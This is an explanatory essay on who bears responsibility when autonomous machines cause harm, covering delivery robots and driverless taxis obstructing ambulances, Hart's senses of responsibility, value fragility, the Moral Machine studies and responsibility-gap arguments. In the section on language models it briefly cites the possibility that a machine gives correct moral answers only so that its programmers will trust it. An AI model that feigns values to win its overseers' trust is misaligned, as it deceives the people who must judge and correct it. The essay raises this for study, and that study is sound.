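# Who Is Responsible for What Autonomous Machines Do, and How Public Expectations of Them Change

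## What responsibility and expectation mean when a machine acts

An autonomous machine is a physical or software system that selects its own actions for a period of time without a person directing each one. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery robots, crewless ships, and software agents that make purchases or change computer systems on a user's behalf. Responsibility for what these machines do is a subject in moral philosophy, law and safety engineering. It is closely related to expectation, because a dispute about a machine's failure is partly about what anyone could reasonably have expected of it.

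An invented case illustrates the basic concepts. A small delivery robot carrying a meal starts over a crossing on a green light. An ambulance carrying a patient comes round the corner with its siren on. The robot stops in the middle of the lane, as it does whenever a large vehicle approaches, and parked cars leave the ambulance no way round. A pedestrian tries to drag the robot to the kerb, and a police officer shouts at it to move. An employee of the delivery company, who watches twelve robots from an office, notices the alert after forty seconds and steers the robot away. The patient survives with lasting damage that a faster journey would have prevented. It later emerges that the company that wrote the software had seen the same fault in its own tests and had told nobody. The city's permit requires the delivery company to pay for any harm its robots cause.

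Real machines have come close to this. The Autopian described a delivery robot that had the right of way at a crossing and stopped a fire truck for about five seconds. In January 2026, a delivery robot and an ambulance carrying a patient collided in Hollywood, and the crew had to transfer the patient to a second ambulance (Nicol, 2026). On 1 March 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, and the ambulance driver had to look for another route (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

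### Four senses of responsibility

The question "Who was responsible for the patient's injury?" could mean any of four things. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished these meanings, and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts them to machines that learn.

Causal responsibility is the broadest kind. Porter and colleagues ask only whether something was a cause of the harm, not whether it was the main one. They use the NESS test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. The robot's halt, the parked cars and the slow response from the office together produced the delay, and there would have been no delay without the halt, so the halt was a cause. The parked cars were also a cause by this test, and most people would want to know more than what the causes were.

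Role-responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. The employee in the office had the duty to move a stuck robot out of the way. Porter and colleagues offer criteria for judging whether the company should have given one person that duty for twelve robots. A role should be clear, suit its context, demand effort in proportion to the need, be achievable with the available support, and not conflict with the person's other duties. Their example of an unrealistic role is having to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly.

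Moral responsibility concerns blame, praise and having to answer for what happened. An event is attributable to a person if she caused it by voluntary choice and could have foreseen it, and others may then fairly ask for her reasons. She is also accountable if she failed in a moral duty or in the care people owe one another, and she then deserves resentment or a demand for an apology. In the incident, the managers at the software company who knew of the fault and kept quiet deserve the most blame.

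Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. Here the delivery company is liable under its permit, although nobody there knew of the fault. The law can impose liability in several ways. In a negligence claim in a common-law country, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, causing harm within the scope of that duty. Strict product liability needs no proof of fault, and vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong. Criminal liability usually requires a guilty state of mind as well as an act, so it overlaps more with moral blame than civil liability does, as Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018) observe in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*.

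The four senses are linked. On the 2023 account, causation is necessary for both liability and moral responsibility, but sufficient for neither. The framework illustrates this with a fictional collision at sea. A crewless cargo ship loses its connection to an operator on shore and switches to autonomous mode. Its poorly maintained cameras are coated in salt, its collision-avoidance system cannot classify the vessel ahead in time, and several of the other vessel's crew die in the collision. The system's failure is the nearest cause. The operator had a duty to steer clear but could not do so with the connection down, and so does not have to answer for that failure, but might have to answer for a failure to raise the alarm. The owner could probably have foreseen that neglected cameras would make a collision more likely. In the version Porter and colleagues work through, the manufacturer pays.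 They add that a claimant may be tempted to pursue whoever designed, made or maintained the cameras, because tracing the software's failure back to a person is much harder. Who pays can therefore depend on what a lawyer can prove, and may have little to do with who was most at fault.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers disagree about much of moral responsibility, but most accounts set two conditions for it. The person must have had some control over what happened, and she must have known, or been in a position to know, what her action might lead to. Both conditions go back to Aristotle, who held that people deserve praise or blame only for what they do voluntarily and knowingly. A person who did not know she would do harm is still open to blame if she took too little care to find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) adds freedom to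 choose as a third condition, which Porter and colleagues treat as part of control.

Computers made both conditions harder to meet long before self-driving cars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports all played a part. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, concluded that it was hard to blame a single person. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The knowledge condition was also harder to meet. One operator testified that she had come to ignore the machine's cryptic error messages because there were so many and most were irrelevant to patient safety.

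Autonomy weakens control because the machine chooses the means. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) distinguish goal autonomy, which the human user keeps, from solution autonomy, which the user hands over. The customer in the incident chose a meal and an address, but not how the robot would cross the road. Engineers lose some control too. Under ordinary certification, they test one vehicle of a type and assume the rest will behave the same way. Porter, Habli and colleagues point out that this reasoning fails if each machine keeps learning after release, because two robots of the same design may then behave differently. A fleet that changes only through central software updates avoids this problem.

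Makers know less about a system that has learned from data because it gives them no readable set of instructions to inspect. Nobody at the software company wrote a rule telling the robot to stop in front of ambulances. Training gave it a general tendency to stop for large vehicles, which is usually sensible. Asking a software agent for its reasons may not help either, since, as Reed and colleagues note, a language model's explanation of a decision need not have any connection with how the model reached it.

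The managers in the incident still meet the knowledge condition, because they knew of the fault from their tests. If the tests had missed it despite reasonable care, the case would be closer to a responsibility gap, in which someone seems to deserve blame for a harm but no person meets the conditions for blame.

### The parties and what each can control

Several parties stand between the design of a machine and the harm it does. The table sets them out for the incident.

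| Party | In the incident | What the party controls | What usually lies beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, which builds the system | The software company | Training, testing, and the warnings it passes on | Where and how others use the system |
| Deployer, which puts it into service | The delivery company | Streets, hours and staffing | Faults that the developer keeps to itself |
| User, who gives it a task or rides in it | The customer | The goal | The means |
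| Supervising human, who watches and steps in | The employee in the office | Intervention, if the alert comes in time | The number of machines to watch |
| Bystander or victim | The pedestrian, the patient | Almost nothing | All the earlier decisions |
| Regulator | The city | Permits, investigations, penalties | Facts that companies do not report |
| The machine | The robot | Its movements from moment to moment | Its own design and purpose |

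Other writers use the names differently. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, calls the developer a "provider" and the user a "deployer".

Reed and colleagues argue that no single party sees or controls the whole chain. Developers know their systems' weak points but not the settings in which others will use them, while users know the setting but may not know the weak points. Commercial secrecy keeps them from sharing some of this knowledge. Some risks also arise only when components from different suppliers interact, so no supplier could have reported them. Reed and colleagues would therefore divide responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, while still holding the regulated user responsible first. They propose this reform for banks, online platforms and data protection, but it suits the robot well. The software company knew about the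 fault, the delivery company knew which streets ambulances use, and the danger came from the two together.

The supervising human is easy to overlook when nobody is in the vehicle. The Texas Tribune reported, citing a preliminary federal investigation, that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus in Austin in January 2026 after one of the company's remote assistants wrongly told it that it could. In a letter of 31 March 2026 to the US vehicle safety regulator, Senator Markey (2026) complained that driverless car companies disclose too little about these workers and differ in where the workers are located, what qualifications they have and how much connection delay is permitted.

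A machine can be a cause and can have tasks. Porter and colleagues argue that it has no moral or legal duties, because it cannot choose to act otherwise and no legal system treats it as a person. Most philosophers and lawyers agree that it has no such duties, though their reasons vary.

### Predictive and normative expectations

A predictive expectation is a belief about what a machine will do, and people revise it when it proves wrong. A normative expectation is a demand about what the machine ought to do. When the machine fails to meet it, people complain but keep the demand.

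The people around the robot hold different expectations of both kinds. The customer predicts that the meal will arrive within half an hour but can tolerate a late one. If the machine were a taxi, the customer would be a passenger and would also demand to arrive unhurt. The pedestrian has seen these robots stop for people many times and relies on them to do so. But the same readiness to stop blocks the ambulance, so a machine can meet one person's demand through behaviour that violates another's.

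A police officer expects a spoken order to work, as it would with a human driver. Moritz's *DoorDash Food Delivery Robot Refuses to Leave SWAT Scene* describes a robot in Arizona that rolled into an armed police operation and did not respond to repeated commands until a technician came to load it onto a truck. Companies also predict how people will behave. In 1st Responder News, a firefighter described a crew that stopped work and moved a ladder and a hose to let a delivery robot through. The robot's logistics manager said afterwards that it would have recognised a traffic cone and kept out. The manager was relying on the crew to put out a cone, but the crew had no reason to know the robot needed one.

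A regulator looks for patterns across a fleet. *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, a July 2026 statement by NHTSA, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, reported that driverless vehicles had repeatedly driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. The agency noted that human drivers who do this face fines and even jail, and it told developers to put their resources into fixing the problem. With each documented case, the agency had come to expect worse behavior from the vehicles, but it had not lowered its demands.

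In the Austin ambulance case, an onlooker and the emergency medical service judged the same event very differently. The onlooker took the blocked street as proof that self-driving cars should not exist. The service had trained for stalled driverless vehicles, and told The Texas Tribune that the delay had no significant effect on patient care. The medics had predicted this kind of failure, which the onlooker apparently had not. People can also carry predictions about human beings over to machines. The Austin school district had issued Waymo 25 tickets since the previous August for passing stopped school buses. An assistant chief of the district's police said that "the Waymos were not learning", whereas human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket.

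In *Breaching the Future*, Nilsson, Crabtree and colleagues (2019) studied what people demand of automated homes. They held two workshops with 32 people in all and showed them slides about Donald, a man with an automated house. In the first version, everything works. In the second, the windows open seemingly at random, and the house sends Donald's car away for recycling to reduce his carbon footprint. The method comes from the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who deliberately disturbed familiar situations to reveal people's unstated expectations.

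At first the participants dismissed the faults as technical limits and predicted that someone would eventually fix them. They began to make demands when they imagined the systems in their own homes. They wanted a system to make clear what it was doing, why, and on whose behalf, before or during the action rather than afterwards. They also wanted it to fit in with people, and not open the windows of an empty house or order chocolate because a five-year-old asked. Finally, they wanted to be able to intervene, although one of them remarked that nobody wants a car's off switch to work at 70 miles an hour. The robot at the crossing would have failed to meet all three demands, because it gave no reason for stopping, did not respond to the siren and gave the pedestrian no way to move it.

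Nilsson and colleagues recruited 20 university staff, using a free lunch, and 12 visitors to a technology festival. The participants reacted to slides rather than living with machines. The study is good evidence of the kinds of demand people make, but not of how common each one is. It also supports the distinction between prediction and demand. Garfinkel argues that people use the same background expectations to make sense of events and to enforce acceptable behaviour, which may be why prediction and demand are so easy to confuse.

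Broken expectations lead to blame. R. Jay Wallace's 1994 theory of moral responsibility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computing and Moral Responsibility* mention, directly connects broken expectations with resentment. An older version of the encyclopedia's entry says that users with unreasonably high expectations of computers tend to blame the computer when it falls short, and then see no need to look into what people did.

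### Driver assistance and automated driving

For cars, an industry standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), sets out in advance what the human has to do at each of six levels. At Level 0, the car gives at most warnings or momentary help. Level 1 assists continuously with either steering or speed, and Level 2 with both. Levels 0 to 2 are driver assistance, so the human drives and must watch the road throughout. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving, in which the system does the whole task while it is engaged. A Level 3 system may prompt the driver to take over, and she must be available to do so. A Level 4 system needs no driver but works only within a limited service area, and a Level 5 system would work everywhere. *Levels of Automation* (2023), from San Francisco's transport agency (SFMTA), notes that Waymo's cars aim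 for Level 4.

A level applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at different levels on a single trip. The level also describes the driver's role, regardless of how well the driver performs it. In the standard's example, a driver who stops monitoring the road while adaptive cruise control is on is neglecting the role of driver but still has it.

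## Why machines are unlikely to share the whole of human values

The SAE levels define which parts of the driving task belong to a person and which to a machine. But a human driver does more than perform this task. She would rather be late than frighten a child, she lets a funeral procession pass, and she obeys a police officer whose signals contradict the traffic light. Her driving test did not cover most of this, but other people expect it of her because they assume she cares about roughly the same things they do.

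That assumption is unsafe with a machine, which may match human judgements in a great many cases and still lack the connected set of values behind them. This is a claim about likelihood, since nobody has proved that a machine could never hold human values. A machine without those values could still behave well most of the time and contain a great deal of information about what people want. Good conduct in tested cases is therefore weaker evidence about untested ones when the driver is a machine than when the driver is a person.

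### A connected set of values

A value complex is the whole set of things a person cares about, along with the weights, exceptions and links to situations that govern how they combine. The things alone make a long list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* reproduces one by the philosopher William Frankena, which includes life, health, pleasure, truth, beauty, friendship, just distribution, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. But a list leaves out most of what a person knows about her own values. Someone who values punctuality also knows that she should let an ambulance pass even if it makes her late, and that being on time matters more when she is going to the airport than when she is going to a shop.

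Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains why trying to derive the whole list of human values from a single one, such as happiness, tends to fail. A weak agent that cares only about happiness may well promote freedom, because freer people are often happier. A powerful one would find more effective means, such as creating a large number of brains set to maximum happiness, and would then have no reason to promote freedom.

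In the same entry, a programmer tries to teach an AI what "worthwhile happiness" is. The AI first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After a correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after another, a person living in a simulation. Each correction adds a fact that the earlier ones did not imply, which is what Arbital means by the intrinsic complexity of value.

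Arbital also uses a counting argument to support its claim that no short formula will capture these facts. There are 256<sup>1000</sup> possible strings of 1,000 bytes but only 256<sup>990</sup> strings of 990 bytes, so at most one long string in 2<sup>80</sup> can have a description ten bytes shorter. Almost all strings are therefore incompressible. However, this argument applies to strings picked at random. Human values come from evolution and upbringing, which have regularities, so a shorter description of them might exist. Arbital concedes that there is no general proof, and relies partly on the record of failed attempts, such as Jeremy Bentham's reduction of all value to pleasure.

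The boldest part of the theory is that value is fragile, so a specification with 950 of its 1,000 bytes correct might achieve none of the value instead of 95 per cent of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, illustrates this in *Value is Fragile*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He imagines a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind seeks the feelings people enjoy without caring whether they correspond to anything real, so it can feel that it has helped a friend when it has helped nobody.

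Yudkowsky is writing about minds powerful enough to determine the whole future. A delivery robot has limited speed and a small battery, and the value it lacks delays an ambulance by a minute. How much one missing value matters depends on how much the machine controls and how hard it pursues its goal, so the strong form of the fragility claim does not apply to ordinary machines.

Arbital's remarks on generalisation do apply here. Factual reasoning has a simple core, roughly a preference for simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. The abilities people evolved for finding fruit trees and avoiding snakes later let them work out how the planets move. If values have no such core, a machine that handles three kinds of moral problem well may still fail at a fourth, which matters a great deal to anyone who has to test it.

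### Where a machine's goals come from

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that an artificial mind need not share any human motives. Compared with the full range of possible minds, those of the political theorist Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill were very similar, because their brains were nearly identical. Even an intelligent alien would probably have motives to do with food, injury and offspring, because it too evolved, and if its species were social it might resent free-riders and care about its reputation. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an artificial mind that only wanted to count grains of sand than one with human values.

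People also go through a long upbringing. In *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, the roboticist Benjamin Kuipers describes moral learning as gradually collecting cases. Parents supply rules and stories, experience adds thousands of situations and their outcomes, and the learner draws an increasingly detailed boundary between right and wrong. Kuipers compares that boundary to a fractal, which simple rules can only approximate.

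The training of a driving network is far narrower. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Self-learning Robots* (Vallor and Bekey, 2017) describes how an algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs, such as pressure on the accelerator, approximate those of a well-driven car. The paper calls this learning to drive, although the network's structure may be very different from that of a driver's brain. Such a system can outperform people on average yet fail where no person would. For example, IBM's Watson defeated the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities.

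The argument from origins is weaker for systems trained on human writing. A language model learns from text by people who did evolve and grow up, including much of what they have said about right and wrong. But the developer still trains the model towards some objective, such as predicting the next word or winning a rater's approval, which has little in common with growing up.

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine would not necessarily work out the right values for itself. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold very complicated goals, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

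Moral realists, who believe in objective moral facts, may object that anyone who fully understood those facts would act on them. Bostrom answers that a machine could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty such understanding requires. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares normally about his future pain unless it will occur on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considered this irrational, but Bostrom's argument requires only that such a man could be very good at getting what he wants.

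The thesis concerns what is possible and not, as Bostrom notes, how easy any particular combination is to build. It is no reason to think that developers who try to instil human values will fail. But it does mean we cannot assume that a machine will come to share human values simply by becoming more capable.

People also behave well because they have something to lose. A driver who ignores an officer risks a fine, the loss of her licence and her neighbours' disapproval, which gives her a reason to obey even when she feels less concern for others. Kuipers notes that when society bars a robot from some activity, only its designer, manufacturer or owner minds. Similarly, the Austin school district's tickets for passing stopped school buses could worry Waymo's managers, but its cars do not care about them. Kuipers leaves open whether robots will ever care about such losses.

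A machine with long-term goals might have a substitute for this motive. Bostrom points out that if others refuse to deal with an agent they cannot trust, the agent has a reason to adopt promise-keeping as a goal and let them verify it. That would require an agent that can revise its own goals and show them to others, unlike a taxi's route planner.

### A planner with no term for courtesy

An invented example shows how a value can go missing from a machine that works as designed. A driverless taxi approaches a school crossing. The crossing guard, who has authority to stop traffic, has raised her hand, but no child has reached the crossing yet. The taxi can drive past her or stop until she waves it on. Its planner rates both manoeuvres from 0 to 1 on progress, collision risk and discomfort, and picks the one with the higher score:

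score = progress − 20 × collision risk − 0.5 × discomfort

| Manoeuvre | Progress | Collision risk | Discomfort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive past the guard | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.65 |
| Stop and wait | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.10 |

The planner drives past the guard. Almost any person would reject that choice, because the guard told the car to stop and the children rely on drivers to obey her. The planner's score has no term for deference to an official, and giving collision risk more weight would not change the choice, since both manoeuvres carry the same risk.

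Suppose the engineers add a penalty *w* for disregarding an official's signal. Driving past now scores 0.65 − *w*, so the taxi stops whenever *w* is greater than 0.55. That afternoon the guard fails to see a cyclist and waves the taxi into his path. Obeying her scores 0.9 for progress, 0.06 for risk and 0.1 for discomfort, which comes to −0.35. Staying put scores 0.10 − *w*, so the taxi stays put only if *w* is less than 0.45, and no single value of *w* makes it act correctly both times.

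The engineers could raise the weight on collision risk from 20 to 30. Any *w* between 0.55 and 0.95 would then work in both cases, but the taxi would also become more hesitant at every other junction in the city. A person doesn't have this problem because she knows the guard's authority is meant to protect people on the road, so it lapses when obeying the guard would injure one of them. The engineers could add that exception, but they would then have to decide what the taxi should do when a builder in a yellow jacket holds up his hand.

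A planner that learns from recorded driving has no list of terms, but it can have the same gap. Arbital warns that training data may not contain the distinctions that matter. If children were already on the crossing in every recording of a crossing guard, the planner cannot learn from those recordings whether a car should stop for the guard or for the children.

Kuipers thinks a self-driving car earns trust mainly in ordinary traffic, by signalling its intentions, taking turns and deferring to others when appropriate. Whether these cars defer to officials has since become a practical issue for regulators, after a Waymo car encountered a police traffic break in California.

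### Disagreement about the weights

Even if the engineers had thought of every term, they would still have to decide how much weight to give each one, and people disagree about that. Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, see no reason to expect any one account of acceptable machine behaviour to satisfy all philosophers, let alone the public. Copying human conduct would not settle the matter either, because people hold robots to somewhat different norms than humans.

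The largest body of evidence on this disagreement comes from an online game. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) showed visitors a self-driving car that could not avoid a fatal crash and asked which of two groups it should spare. Each session had 13 dilemmas, which varied nine factors: species, number of lives, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

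Awad and colleagues calculated how much each factor changed a group's chance of being spared, averaged over all the other factors. The strongest preferences were for humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones, which amounts to sparing the young about three times in four. This preference for the young conflicts with rules that a German ethics commission proposed in 2017, which forbid any distinction by personal features such as age.

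The researchers then found three clusters among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists of Latin America and several countries with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also had a weaker preference for humans over pets. Respondents from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers, and those from countries with more unequal incomes gave more weight to a character's social status.

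These are mostly differences of degree. Almost half a million respondents filled in a demographic survey, and dividing them by age, education, sex, income, politics or religion did not reverse any of the nine preferences. Men and women both tended to spare women, for instance, though women did so more. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people disagree about weights than that they disagree about what matters, but disagreement about weights is still a problem for an engineer who has to choose *w*.

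The sample was self-selected, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as the final word on what societies prefer. The forced choice is a more serious problem, because respondents who thought sex should not count had no way to say so. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, put similar questions to 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, and gave about half of them a third option, to treat both groups equally. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women, but 97.9 per cent of those offered the third option took it.

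Bigman and Gray then checked whether people chose "equally" only because the phrase does not mention killing. When they reworded the option so that the car would decide whom to kill without considering personal features, 92.6 per cent still wanted it to ignore gender. Lawfulness was the exception, with 53.1 per cent preferring to spare people who were obeying the law.

This suggests that people in those two countries widely agree on what a car should ignore, but that agreement does not determine what the car should do. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a car that ignores sex could choose at random, alternate between victims or stay on course, and different people would die under each rule. In their study, too, most people mainly wanted impartiality, and staying on course was the most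 attractive way to achieve it.

Many writers object to the whole approach because such dilemmas are rare and artificial. Kuipers says that near misses are far more common, and that a good driver avoids most dilemmas by acting several seconds earlier. When a ball rolls out between parked cars, she brakes at once in case a child is chasing it. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* summarises Johannes Himmelreich's criticisms, including that the dilemmas turn a political question about rules for public roads into a purely moral one. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios were unrealistically certain, because the car always knew who was a child and who would die. They reply that society needs a rule in advance even if such cases are rare. The philosopher Geoff Keeling also defends the relevance of these dilemmas in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for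 the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019).

The critics are right that the experiment is a poor guide to programming a car, but people still disagree about how a car should behave in ordinary traffic. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* suggests studying how aggressively a car should merge in heavy traffic, and whether it should hurry when a passenger is seriously ill. A car faces such choices far more often than fatal dilemmas, and each one requires weighing competing values.

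### Judgements and values in language models

Language models are the best evidence against the idea that machines cannot capture human values. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had long treated human value as very hard to specify. In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that OpenAI's GPT-4 had already weakened their case, because it usually gave sensible answers to ethical questions and did what users meant rather than what they literally said. He concluded that people would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good or bad and get answers about as reliable as an ordinary person's. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes.

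Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a highly intelligent machine to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was making the machine's own preferences match. Another participant compared the proposal to phoning a stranger to ask what is good, which is a short instruction but does not make the caller act on the answer.

Barnett's argument succeeds against one version of the problem. Engineers need not write out the value complex by hand if a model can learn much of it from text, and a language model could supply the common sense missing in the crossing guard case. The remaining dispute is over what would count as evidence that a system holds a value, because correct answers alone cannot show whether it does. One critic of Yudkowsky asked how anybody could know that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences without having them. Arbital describes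 the opposite possibility, that a machine may give correct moral answers because they make its programmers trust it.

Vojta Kovarik, another participant, offered a more practical test. He was willing to grant that language models already cared about people's preferences, but asked how robustly. A robust value would not compete with other aims such as accurate prediction, would generalise beyond the pursuit of approval, and would persist when the model became part of a powerful, long-running agent. He would have been more optimistic if developers could, without external filters, build models that users could not talk out of their rules. These tests concern conduct under pressure, so a model could do well on a moral questionnaire and still fail all of them.

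A model's agreement with people's questionnaire answers shows little about shared values unless it holds when the question changes. A model that perfectly reproduced the Moral Machine's averages, for example, would choose to save women over men, but nearly all of Bigman and Gray's respondents rejected that policy once they had the option.

### What follows for responsibility

A machine can behave acceptably without sharing human values. Cave and colleagues distinguish three things that the phrase "ethical machine" can mean: acceptable behaviour, the ability to reason about ethical problems, and moral responsibility. A cash machine that does not defraud its users has only the first. Kuipers likewise wants robots to follow social norms and does not think they must be moral agents to do so. Vallor and Bekey hold that people remain accountable for what such machines do because people deliberately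 design them.

An examiner can license a human driver after a short test because he assumes she already has most of the values she will need. If he cannot assume this of a machine, someone has to specify its conduct, check it and answer for it. For the taxi, that means deciding that it should stop for a crossing guard, testing whether it does when the crossing is empty, and explaining the decision if a child gets hurt. An engineer who sets *w* at 0.3 has chosen a car that drives past the guard, and others can fairly ask why, but no engineer picks that number when a system learns its weights from data.

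## The argument that no one is responsible for a machine that learns

A machine that learns its settings from data and keeps adjusting them in use may cause harm through a setting that nobody chose or knew about. In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that holding any person responsible for such harm is unjust. The problem is named after his paper.

Matthias starts from the usual division of responsibility between a machine's maker and its operator. The manual gives the operator control over the machine by specifying what it will do, and responsibility passes to her with that control. Even a candle has an unwritten manual, which is what people expect candles to do. An owner who uses a candle properly and burns down his house is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because people do not expect that. This arrangement needs a fixed set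 of expected behaviours, which a machine that keeps learning does not have.

### The premises and the lift

The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it.
2. She has enough control only if she can predict what the machine will do in the situation at hand.
3. Some machines change their own rules as they work, so neither maker nor operator can predict, even in principle, what they will do in a given situation.
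4. Nobody can supervise these machines closely enough to make up for this.
5. Society cannot do without them.

Conclusion: there will be harms for which it is unjust to hold anyone responsible, and society cannot avoid them.

Matthias does not state the second premise separately, but he needs it to get from a failure of prediction to a lack of control.

One of his examples is a lift system in an office tower. The software learns by trying different ways of sending lifts around the building and keeping those that shorten waiting times. If a conference fills the 34th floor for a week, the system should learn to leave idle lifts there, and unlearn this when the conference ends. One day it strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at great financial cost.

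The building's operator gave no command that caused the delay. The maker can say that its algorithm had no bug, and perhaps that mathematicians had proved it would eventually reach the lowest possible overall waiting time. But a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors while it learns. By the day of the failure, the lifts had adapted to the building's traffic, so the maker could not have predicted this particular wait. No one could have checked the movements of all the lifts as they happened, either. Nobody is therefore responsible, according to the first premise.

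The argument depends mostly on its third premise. With an ordinary program, a programmer can inspect every line, so an unpredicted failure is usually somebody's mistake. Matthias describes how inspection becomes harder as techniques change. A neural network has no readable rules, so people have to test it to learn what it will do, and if it keeps learning in use, the tests go out of date. The words "in principle" are essential because if more testing would have revealed the half-hour wait, the maker was either careless or willing to take the risk, and there is no gap in responsibility.

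The premise is true of a single wait, but not of many waits taken together. Suppose the software makes 10,000 decisions a day and tries something new in one out of every hundred. The maker knows that there will be about 100 experiments a day and that some will go badly, though not which passenger will suffer. Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge in a footnote because it is no guarantee against errors. But people rightly blame a driver who speeds past a school for taking the risk, even though she cannot predict whether she will hit a child. In another footnote, Matthias concedes that the maker might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual did not properly warn of the dangers. Several replies to him build on this idea that someone can be responsible for the decision to use a machine without having foreseen what it would do.

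Matthias's example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer raises a different difficulty. Its designers made it report cancer whenever it was in doubt, because a false alarm is less dangerous than a missed tumour. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the programmer even if a false alarm causes a healthy patient great suffering. That seems right, but the designers foresaw this kind of error and chose it for a good reason. They escape blame because they did nothing wrong, and the program's unpredictability has little to do with it.

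### When someone has to answer for a death

Society could accept the consequences of a missed meeting, as it does with other accidents that are nobody's fault. Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that it cannot treat deaths in war this way. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. In his example, the machine has reasons for the killing, perhaps that prisoners are expensive to guard, but they do not justify it. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime.

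Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine could be responsible. The programmers deserve blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns from experience can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Sparrow argues that the more a weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer who took the risk of sending it. Officers also take a risk when they fire artillery that may miss, but a shell does not choose its target. Sparrow rules out the machine as well, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.

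Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but do not understand enough to bear the blame. A just war requires that someone can be held responsible for its deaths, as a minimum of respect for the enemy, so he concludes that armies should not use these weapons. Requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects armies to drop that requirement because combat is fast and radio links are weak.

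The step about the officer is the least convincing. Sparrow grants that the comparison with artillery may hold if autonomy means only unpredictability. He therefore needs a richer kind of autonomy, in which orders influence the machine's choices without determining them, and he admits that its nature "must remain somewhat mysterious". He also accepts that the weapons of 2007 were like other long-range weapons that may go astray. An officer who knows that a weapon might bomb surrendering troops, but still sends it where troops may surrender, is at least open to a charge of recklessness. Similarly, a building owner who installs learning lifts can be asked to justify that decision.

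In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, John Danaher turns from war to everyday robots and separates compensation from punishment. If a robot injures someone in a way nobody could foresee, a negligence claim may fail, but the victim can still be compensated through strict or vicarious liability or an insurance fund. A desire for punishment is much harder to satisfy, because punishment is supposed to go to someone who deserves it. For Danaher, that means a person who intended the harm, or was reckless or grossly negligent about it.

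In another of Matthias's examples, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery, then runs into a small child and injures him. The child's parents may want someone punished, but the robot has no guilty mind, and its designers neither intended the injury nor recklessly ignored the danger. Even if the designers deserve a little blame, a large team shares it, and each person's part is far too small to match the harm. Danaher calls this mismatch a retribution gap.

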